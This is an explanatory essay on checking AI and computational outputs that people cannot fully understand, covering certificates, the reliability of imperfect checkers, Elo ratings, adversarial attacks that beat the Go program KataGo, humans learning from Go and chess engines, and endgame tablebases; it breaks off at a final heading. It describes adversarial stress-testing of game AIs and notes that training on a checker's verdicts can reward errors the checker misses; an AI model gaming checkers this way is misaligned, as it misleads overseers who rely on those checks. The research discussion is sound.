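# Verifying outputs that exceed human comprehension

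## What it means to check an output nobody understands

An opaque output is an answer from an AI system or other computation whose claim people can state but whose reasons no one can fully follow. A chess engine's move, a proof of several million lines, a predicted protein structure or a circuit laid out by an optimisation program may be opaque in this sense. Verifying such an output means judging whether it is right without fully understanding the reasons for it. Mathematicians, computer scientists, engineers and philosophers of science have all worked on parts of this problem.

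Some of it is older than computers. On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, presented this equation to the American Mathematical Society:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 took a long search, which Cole (1903) described in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*. He first used the known form of any possible factor to sift the first sixteen million natural numbers, and found no factors. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because x² − y² equals (x − y)(x + y) and so gives two factors. He found 381,015,982,504² − 380,822,274,783².

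A reader can check the result without any of this by doubling 1 sixty-seven times, subtracting 1, multiplying the two factors and comparing. According to the Mathematical Association of America, Cole did this silently at the meeting, and in 1911 he told the mathematician E. T. Bell that the factorisation had taken him "three years of Sundays". Cole's own paper mentions neither the silence nor the Sundays. *How Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903*, a draft reconstruction by shreevatsa, treats the Sundays and the applause as Bell's story, still to be tested for plausibility. The draft also leaves open how Cole found so many of the remainders that his search started from, but these uncertainties about the history cast no doubt on the product.

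According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but without finding its factors. Cole reports that Lucas also announced, based on his calculations, that 2⁸⁹ − 1 is composite. That number is actually prime. A reader in 1903 who had only Lucas's two claims would have understood both but had no quick way to see that one was wrong.

Cole's multiplication proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, but it doesn't show whether the two factors are prime. They are, but proving that takes separate work.

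### Three ways of not understanding

"Nobody understands it" can mean that people do not understand what an output claims, that they cannot tell whether each step behind it is right, or that they do not see why the result holds. These failures do not always occur together, and a check may require understanding only the claim. Cole's audience, for example, only had to know what a factor is to check his result.

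A person can also check an output without following the steps that produced it. Suppose a program receives a guest list and a list of pairs who have quarrelled, and must decide whether two tables are enough to keep every quarrelling pair apart. It answers yes and prints a seating plan. The host can go through the quarrels and confirm that no pair shares a table, without knowing how the program searched or whether its code contains mistakes.

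People may be able to check that a result holds before they can explain why. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller stated in its general form in 1939, concerns maps that move each point of a space to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. Keller conjectured that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. A map that sends two different points to the same place cannot be reversed, so one such map with a constant non-zero determinant would refute the conjecture.

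On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced one, which he had found with the company's language model Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, and the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Confirming this collision takes only arithmetic with fractions. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only derivatives of polynomials. *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture* (2026) notes that a reader can check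 the whole refutation by hand, or separately in exact rational arithmetic on a computer.

The understanding came later. van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had worked on the problem since 1985 and found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example, beyond the use of an AI model. He wrote his note to show how someone could have found it with elementary mathematics. A geometric explanation by Speyer, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve, dates from 23 July according to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*. For those four days the example was as checkable as it is now. (The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.)

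The eminent mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among those who had earlier claimed proofs of the conjecture, but other mathematicians found subtle errors in every one, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Readers of a prose proof have to judge every step, and experts can miss a bad one, whereas checking the counterexample takes arithmetic at three points and one determinant.

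Not understanding the claim itself is a more serious problem. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter worries that AI systems will express scientific findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones. Nobody could check such a finding by calculation, because nobody would understand what it claimed.

### Certificates and checking advantage

A checker is the person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects an output. The checking advantage is how much easier it is to judge an output than to produce it. This advantage was enormous for Cole's factorisation. Cook observes in *Automation and Validation* that verifying a solution often takes far less computation than finding it.

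The advantage usually comes from a certificate, extra data delivered with an answer that lets a simple procedure confirm it. The two factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 are a certificate that it is composite. Cole's generation had Lucas's result without a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) turned the idea into a principle of software design. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an answer y, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made y wrong. A certifying program also returns a certificate w, and a separate checker accepts (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is the correct answer for x.

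Their introductory example is the seating problem in abstract form, which is to decide whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that every line joins a red point to a blue one. The program returns a colouring as the certificate if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so the starting point of an odd one would need to be both red and blue. For example, if five guests form a ring in which each has quarrelled with the next, they cannot be split between two tables without seating two who have quarrelled together. The user does not need to know the theorem that every uncolourable network contains such a loop, only to see that this loop rules out a colouring.

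According to McConnell and colleagues, the checker must be simple, and the user must also find it easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer. Otherwise, the user has only replaced blind trust in the program with blind trust in the checker. When both conditions hold, the program that found the answer can be as complicated as one likes. Mehlhorn points out in lecture slides that its owner could even keep it secret and publish only the checker.

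A rejection carries less information than an acceptance, because the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and only the certificate faulty. Certificates are also not available for every problem. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, including ones for the standard problems of an introductory course, but also of many problems for which nobody had yet devised a natural certificate.

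Outside mathematics, checking an answer can be no easier than producing one. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a medical system that recommends a treatment doctors consider inadvisable but that would work better than theirs. Doctors who grade the recommendation against their own knowledge will mark it as an error, because they are comparing it with the answer they would have given. Their check can be no better than that answer.

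### Epistemic opacity

The usual term for a process that people cannot follow is "epistemically opaque", which comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning roughly the parts that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. The weaker kind of opacity can be temporary. Cole's search was opaque to a listener who had seen only the multiplication, and much less so to one who then read the paper. Humphreys holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque, because they run through so many operations so quickly that no person or group could examine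 and justify each one.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear what counts as a relevant element. If an element is a large block of computation, such as the state of a simulated climate at one moment, there are few of them and a scientist may know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. He considers a repair by Durán and Formanek, who call a process opaque when people cannot survey all the steps of the justification, but he finds it too narrow. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity does not come from human limitations.

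All these definitions concern the process or method, but how well people understand a process doesn't determine whether they can check its output. An essentially opaque process can produce an output with a certificate that is easy to check. Checking a bare verdict may require repeating the work, even if everyone understands the process that produced it.

### How much an acceptance is worth

Most checkers are less reliable than multiplication. They sometimes reject right outputs and sometimes accept wrong ones, and the value of an acceptance then depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of outputs that are right before any checking, a the share of right outputs that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, also called the false acceptance rate. Out of all outputs, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. So the probability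 that an accepted output is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Even with the same checker, the share of accepted outputs that are right depends on how many were right to begin with. If a checker accepts 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, and half of 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 475 right ones and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of what it accepts is right. If only 2% of the 1,000 are right, it accepts 19 of the 20 right outputs and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 28% of what it accepts is right.

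Shares that low do occur on hard problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 per problem, and reports a success rate of 3% per attempt. If every attempt had ended in a claimed proof, only about 37% of the proofs accepted by a checker with the rates above would have been right. To raise that figure to 99%, b would have to fall to about 0.0003, which means accepting only three of every ten thousand wrong proofs. The evaluation in fact required formal verification of every solution, in which each inference is checked mechanically. The true p among claimed proofs may well be higher than 3%, since an attempt can also end with no claim.

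Estimating p is generally awkward because it depends on what one counts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which an AI system screened 700 Erdős conjectures labeled "open" and human experts evaluated the results. Thirteen were counted as addressed, but for eight of those the project had found an existing solution in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open. The ratio 13/700 is therefore not a rate of successful proof.

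Equivalently, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/b. If a equals b, acceptance is not evidence either way. If b is larger than a, because wrong answers look better to the checker than right ones, acceptance is evidence against the output. Manheim's doctors may be in this position with treatments beyond their own knowledge.

b depends on the wrong outputs the checker receives as well as on the checker itself, so a single measurement of b may not hold when those outputs change. Suppose nine wrong outputs in ten are crude and the checker accepts 1% of those, while one in ten is polished and the checker accepts 41% of those. The average is 5%. If some process then removes the crude ones before they reach the checker, b rises to 41%. With p still at one half, the probability that an accepted output is right falls from 95% to about 70%.

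Selection of this kind is common. A producer may draft twenty answers to a question and keep submitting them until one passes. If all twenty are wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. Training an AI system on a checker's verdicts can have a similar effect, because it rewards whatever the checker accepts, including errors the checker misses. Cook remarks that AI results are "plausible by construction, though not always correct", so a reviewer who judges by plausibility is relying on a quality that right and wrong outputs share. Selection does not weaken a certificate like Cole's, because no two wrong factors multiply to 2⁶⁷ − 1. Apart from slips in the arithmetic, b is therefore zero, and an acceptance is conclusive even when p is tiny and the producer is trying to deceive.

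### Other checks

Few outputs are as easy to check as a pair of factors, so people use many other checks. They can test a game-playing program against opponents and count the results or, if the game is small enough, have a computer work out the exact value of every position. A proof assistant, which is software that checks each inference mechanically, can go through a proof that no person could read. Someone can then compare the formal statement it checked with what the author meant. People can also split a long output into parts and judge each separately, or look for contradictions between several outputs even when nobody knows the right answer. Scientists can test a prediction by experiment, and engineers can test a design or a piece of code against a precise statement of what it must do. Modellers can compare a simulation with measurements and with problems whose solutions they know. People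 can also record what happens after they act on an output and count how often its source has been right before.

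## Judging superhuman game moves by results, and learning from them afterwards

Nobody can attach a short certificate to a move in chess or Go. A proof that the move is best would have to cover every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Computers have completed such proofs only for chess positions with a handful of pieces, as the next section describes. The result of a game is far easier to check. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm a checkmate. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A beginner can count the score without being able to find any of the winner's moves.

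People can therefore measure players who are much stronger than they are. Manheim contrasts this with asking experts to grade moves. In 1970 grandmasters could grade the moves of the chess program Mac Hack VI, because they played much better than it did. By the late 1990s grading no longer worked, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

### Elo ratings

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised it for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A in a game between them is

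E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games A should score about 91 points, for example from 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Each further 400 points multiplies A's odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.99.

After a game, each player's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant such as 20. If A is the favourite by 400 points, A gains only about 1.8 points for a win but loses about 18 for a defeat. The calculation uses only results, so nobody has to judge the moves.

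The formula also works backwards, from a score to a rating gap. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, 3–0. A few months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat Master 89–11, as Gobet and Sala (2019) recount in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. That score corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 360 points, give or take roughly 100 points because there were only 100 games. The 3–0 score against Ke Jie allows no such estimate, because a player who wins every game could be 300 points ahead or 3,000. Manheim points out that strength well beyond the human level therefore has to be measured in games between programs.

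Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change no prediction. Two lists can therefore be compared only through games that connect them. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, put Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, at 2851 and the chess program Stockfish 16 at over 3550. Taken at face value, a gap of 700 points gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.98. Stockfish is undoubtedly stronger, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain because leading players rarely play rated games against engines.

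### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company Google DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. At move 37 of the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, higher than players normally play at that stage. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the move surprised both the commentators and Lee. AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would make it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022). That figure estimates how unusual the move was and doesn't measure its quality.

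AlphaGo won the game, and the match by 4–1. Lee later said that the program's moves had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right (quoted in Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*). Schut and colleagues call move 37 "exceptionally strong", and people still discuss it as an example of machine knowledge that humans lacked.

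The win is weak evidence for that verdict. AlphaGo and Lee each made about a hundred moves, and the result depended on all of them. A player can also win after a poor move if the opponent fails to punish it. Suppose AlphaGo would win 75% of the time if move 37 was good and 65% of the time if it was a small mistake. By the rule in the previous section, a win multiplies the odds that the move was good by 0.75/0.65, or about 1.15. Someone who gave the move a 50% chance of being good should raise that to about 54%.

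Experts' surprise doesn't show whether a move is good either, because blunders also surprise them. In the second game of his 1997 match against the IBM computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov was so astonished by its play that he accused IBM of cheating. Gobet and Sala report that he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years.

A more direct test is to play many games from the position after the move and many from the position after an alternative, then compare the win rates. It takes about 170 games from each position for a difference between 75% and 65% to be twice its standard error, and about 17,000 for a difference of one percentage point. The result also depends on who plays, since a move may work against people but fail against a program that finds the right reply.

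In practice, people use a strong engine to grade moves. The engine searches through possible continuations and estimates the probability of winning after each candidate move, quickly enough to grade millions of moves. People trust these estimates because the engine wins games, but if it evaluates some kinds of position badly, its grades will be bad there too. Tests for inconsistency, which a later section covers, can reveal some of these errors without a stronger engine.

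### How amateurs' victims beat a superhuman program

KataGo is a Go program that many amateurs and professionals use for practice and analysis. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program usually also searches ahead before moving, and it plays better the more positions it visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. They then trained programs solely to beat it.

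KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. It could run KataGo's network on any position and used the moves the network would choose in its search, but it couldn't see the network's weights. The attacker started with a random network and played an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers had it play a stronger version or let KataGo search further.

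The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, through what looks like a technicality. KataGo passed too early, which let the attacker end the game while a few of its stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, the stones prevented it from counting that territory. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. Even judging moves by results depends on which rules decide the winner.

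Training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

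This attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe these results because they give each player one number and so rank all players in a single order of strength. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above it, and KataGo is itself far above any amateur, so the Elo formula predicts that an amateur should almost never beat the attacker.

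In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before its opponent captured the ring of stones. Anyone using KataGo to judge the moves would have accepted its losing moves as good until it was too late.

Other superhuman Go programs shared the weakness. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine extra stones would win practically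 every game against any opponent. Since different programs can share a weakness, a second engine's agreement with the first is less reassuring than it seems.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

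Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence again after KataGo had trained on such positions for longer. They also ran nine rounds in which they trained a copy of KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved copy. Finally, they built a new Go program using a vision transformer, a neural network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network works through the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They estimated that the new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move.

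New attackers beat every one of these programs:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

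The rates come from different attackers, so they don't show how one attacker's win rate changes as search increases. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and the one that won 42% at 65,536 visits came from the nine rounds themselves. The defences made attacks harder, but the 81% attacker still needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

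Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The variations look much alike to a person, and none is much harder to defend against than another, but training the programs against one did not reliably protect them from the next. The 91% attack was different in that it led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing a stone.

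A rating measures average performance in the positions that opponents usually bring about. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their own work, so ordinary play presumably reached such positions rarely. An attacker seeks them out, which is the kind of selection described in the previous section. KataGo is probably still excellent at judging moves in a professional's ordinary game.

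### Better moves in professional Go

If people could learn why the programs' moves work, they would depend less on results and referees. Shin and colleagues looked for signs of learning in more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, considering only the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo as the referee. Their quality index for a move is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowered the chance of winning, compared with KataGo's choice. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the index would be 97.

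The quality of human play in Go changed little over the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when superhuman programs appeared and became available. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their data. These novel moves came earlier in the game after the programs appeared, even though a growing stock of past games tends to push them later.

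The novel moves also became better. Before 2016, a novel move scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, other moves scored 0.60 points higher than before and novel moves 1.11 points higher, so the difference shrank to about 0.09 points.

Players might score better because they have memorised engine moves, which an engine referee would rate highly, and not because they understand the game better. Go players have followed authority before. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that had grown popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate, but soon vanished from professional play after the great player Go Seigen called it poor in 1996. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a steep rise since 2017 in how often human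 moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, as one would expect if players were copying.

Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation hypothesis in several ways. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Move quality rose between moves 21 and 50 as well, where players could hardly have memorised the answers because 99% of opening sequences were new by move 21. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choice, where a memorised line would no longer help.

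Novel moves still came earlier when the researchers counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between engines to the data and dated them just before superhuman programs arrived, so that a sequence copied from those games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These results make it unlikely that players only recited engine lines, but they are weaker evidence that players understood the reasons for the moves. A player could notice that engines often prefer a certain shape, adopt it as a habit and use it successfully in new positions without knowing why it works. A player who learned this way would pass every one of these tests. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be its second choice, or another engine's first.

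A comparison among Korean players offers some evidence on whether the programs caused the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues summarise another study by Shin's group, of Go players in the Korean army who had no access to an open-source engine of the new kind. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Army service may have affected the soldiers' play in other ways, but a general change in Korean Go would probably have reached both groups.

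The opening moves themselves changed less. Beheim studied the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, and found that the programs had disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because players can begin in familiar ways and still play the next 58 moves better.

### Chess players and their engines

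Chess players began training with computers much earlier. Bilalić and colleagues summarise Gaessler and Piezunka's study of the 1980s, when West German players had steady access to chess computers and Soviet players did not. The West Germans improved more. The machines were much weaker than the best humans then, so the players benefited from always having an opponent available. The study therefore provides little evidence about learning from moves that nobody understands.

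Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16 to grade more than 11.6 million moves played from 1985 to 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 players under 20 and top 20 over 65. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level often know by heart, and everything after move 60. The best players began to improve in the mid-to-late 1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s. The best juniors improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet gave players access to strong programs and large collections of games.

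Engines based on neural networks had no significant effect on the best chess players by 2021, but Go professionals improved soon after such engines appeared. Publicly available chess engines had already matched the highest human ratings by 2006. The difference may be because chess players had been learning from superhuman engines for a decade, while superhuman play arrived suddenly in Go. The best chess players may also have had little room left to improve.

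Results may also miss some of what players learn. Carlsen said in 2019 that the influence of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, had made him "a very different player in terms of style". A player can change style without making better moves on average, or can learn ideas that work against human opponents but that an engine doesn't rate more highly.

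### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Some researchers have looked for knowledge inside the programs themselves. McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's neural network in 2022 and found that it encoded concepts human chess players already use. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that humans did not have and see whether strong players could learn them.

AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of the same length, v, which assigns a weight to each number. They compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with one that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers at the same step of the two lines, they required that

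v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, so that the concept was at least as strongly present in the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Among all the lists that satisfied these conditions, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at or near zero.

Many lists found in this way were useless or already familiar to people. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept more accurately than patterns from human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

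Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's intended moves for the same puzzles, without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

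| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The final puzzles were new to them, so they could not have improved by memorising solutions. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. The number of rises and falls alone is weaker evidence, because if both were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time.

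The experiment had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. The grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think players of this strength always look for unobvious ideas and are less likely to need the hint. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance. AlphaZero supplied both the lessons and the correct answers, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters predicted its moves. The experiment did not test whether those moves were the best available.

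People can now explain some of these moves. In one puzzle a grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king, so the detour is worthwhile even though it seems to waste time. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still has the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A competent player can follow this reasoning once someone points out the pawn.

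The concept behind the move is less clear. A second puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move, a transfer of pieces across the board and a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve the placement of White's pieces and exploit weaknesses in unusual ways, but they admit it is not obvious exactly what the plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

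## Chess endgame tablebases: exact answers without explanations

AlphaZero found the moves in the grandmasters' puzzles by searching and estimating, so some of them could have been mistakes. For chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, endgame tablebases give exact results. They record who wins if both sides play perfectly, or that the game is a draw, and how far away a win is. A player can look up which moves win, but the tablebase doesn't explain why.

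### Working backwards from checkmate

Programs build these tables by retrograde analysis, which the mathematician Richard Bellman proposed in 1965. A program lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. To find White's wins, it then takes these steps:

1. Mark every checkmate of Black as lost for Black.
2. Mark a position with White to move as won if at least one move leads to a position already marked as lost for Black.
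3. Mark a position with Black to move as lost if every legal move leads to a position already marked as won for White.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear.

The program finds Black's wins in the same way, with the colours swapped. Any position still without a mark is a draw.

A toy game with seven positions shows how this works:

| Position | Player to move | Positions one move away |
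|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | none (checkmate) |
| 2 | White | 1, 6 |
| 3 | Black | 2 |
| 4 | White | 3, 6 |
| 5 | Black | 2, 4 |
| 6 | Black | 2, 7 |
| 7 | White | 6 |

White can move from position 2 to position 1, which is checkmate, so 2 is won in one half-move (one move by one player). Black's only move from 3 leads to 2, so 3 is lost in two. White can move from 4 to 3, so 4 is won in three. From 5, Black can move to 2 or 4, and both are won for White. Black lasts longer by choosing 4, so 5 is lost in four. Positions 6 and 7 never get a mark. Black moves from 6 to 7, White has to move back, and they can repeat this forever, so both are draws.

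Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions before it can build a new one. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and pawn, which depends on 175 other eight-piece endings. The program would need only eight if it assumed that pawns always become queens, but it would get some positions wrong because players occasionally have to promote to a lesser piece.

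### Sizes and records

The tables are complete for up to seven pieces. The most compact set is Syzygy, whose generator Ronald de Man wrote:

| Pieces | Positions | Size of the Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | 1,500–2,000 TB (estimate) |

A team at Moscow State University computed seven-piece tables on a supercomputer in 2012, leaving out some lopsided endings. Those tables store the number of moves to checkmate and take up about 140 TB. The Syzygy tables instead store the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Generating the seven-piece Syzygy set took five months in 2018, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*.

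Eight-piece tablebases are still incomplete. In 2025 Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky published tables for positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote until a capture occurs. Because only a capture can break up such a pair, these positions can be computed without the other eight-piece tables. They make up 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. One comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that moving the bishop into the corner was Black's only way to draw, and the table confirms this.

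De Man has written a program that could in principle compute the full eight-piece set on ordinary hardware. In May 2026 he wrote that he didn't expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030 (posting as syzygy, *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). He sees storage as the real problem, since somebody would have to host about 2,000 TB. The largest single eight-piece ending has 87 trillion positions (Kryukov, 2026, *Tablebase suggestion*).

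The longest wins have grown with the number of pieces. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which White needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture. *Rook handling* (2005) reports a seven-piece win in 290 moves, found by Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval. In the longest seven-piece case, which the Moscow team found in 2012, Black can last for 1,034 half-moves. By 2022 Bourzutschky had an eight-piece position that White wins in 584 moves.

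People can replay these wins but struggle to see any plan in them. In another of Stiller's positions, a rook and bishop beat two knights, and the first capture comes on move 223. White first walks the king down the edge of the board into a corner. The bishop goes to one corner on move 39, to the opposite corner on move 45 and back again on move 60. A Dutch chess writer who published the moves thought a grandmaster would handle such endings no better than a beginner. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) points out that "better" and "worse" have no meaning in a tablebase. Players normally judge progress by whether their position is improving, but every position in this sequence is already won, and only the number of moves remaining changes.

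### People against the tables

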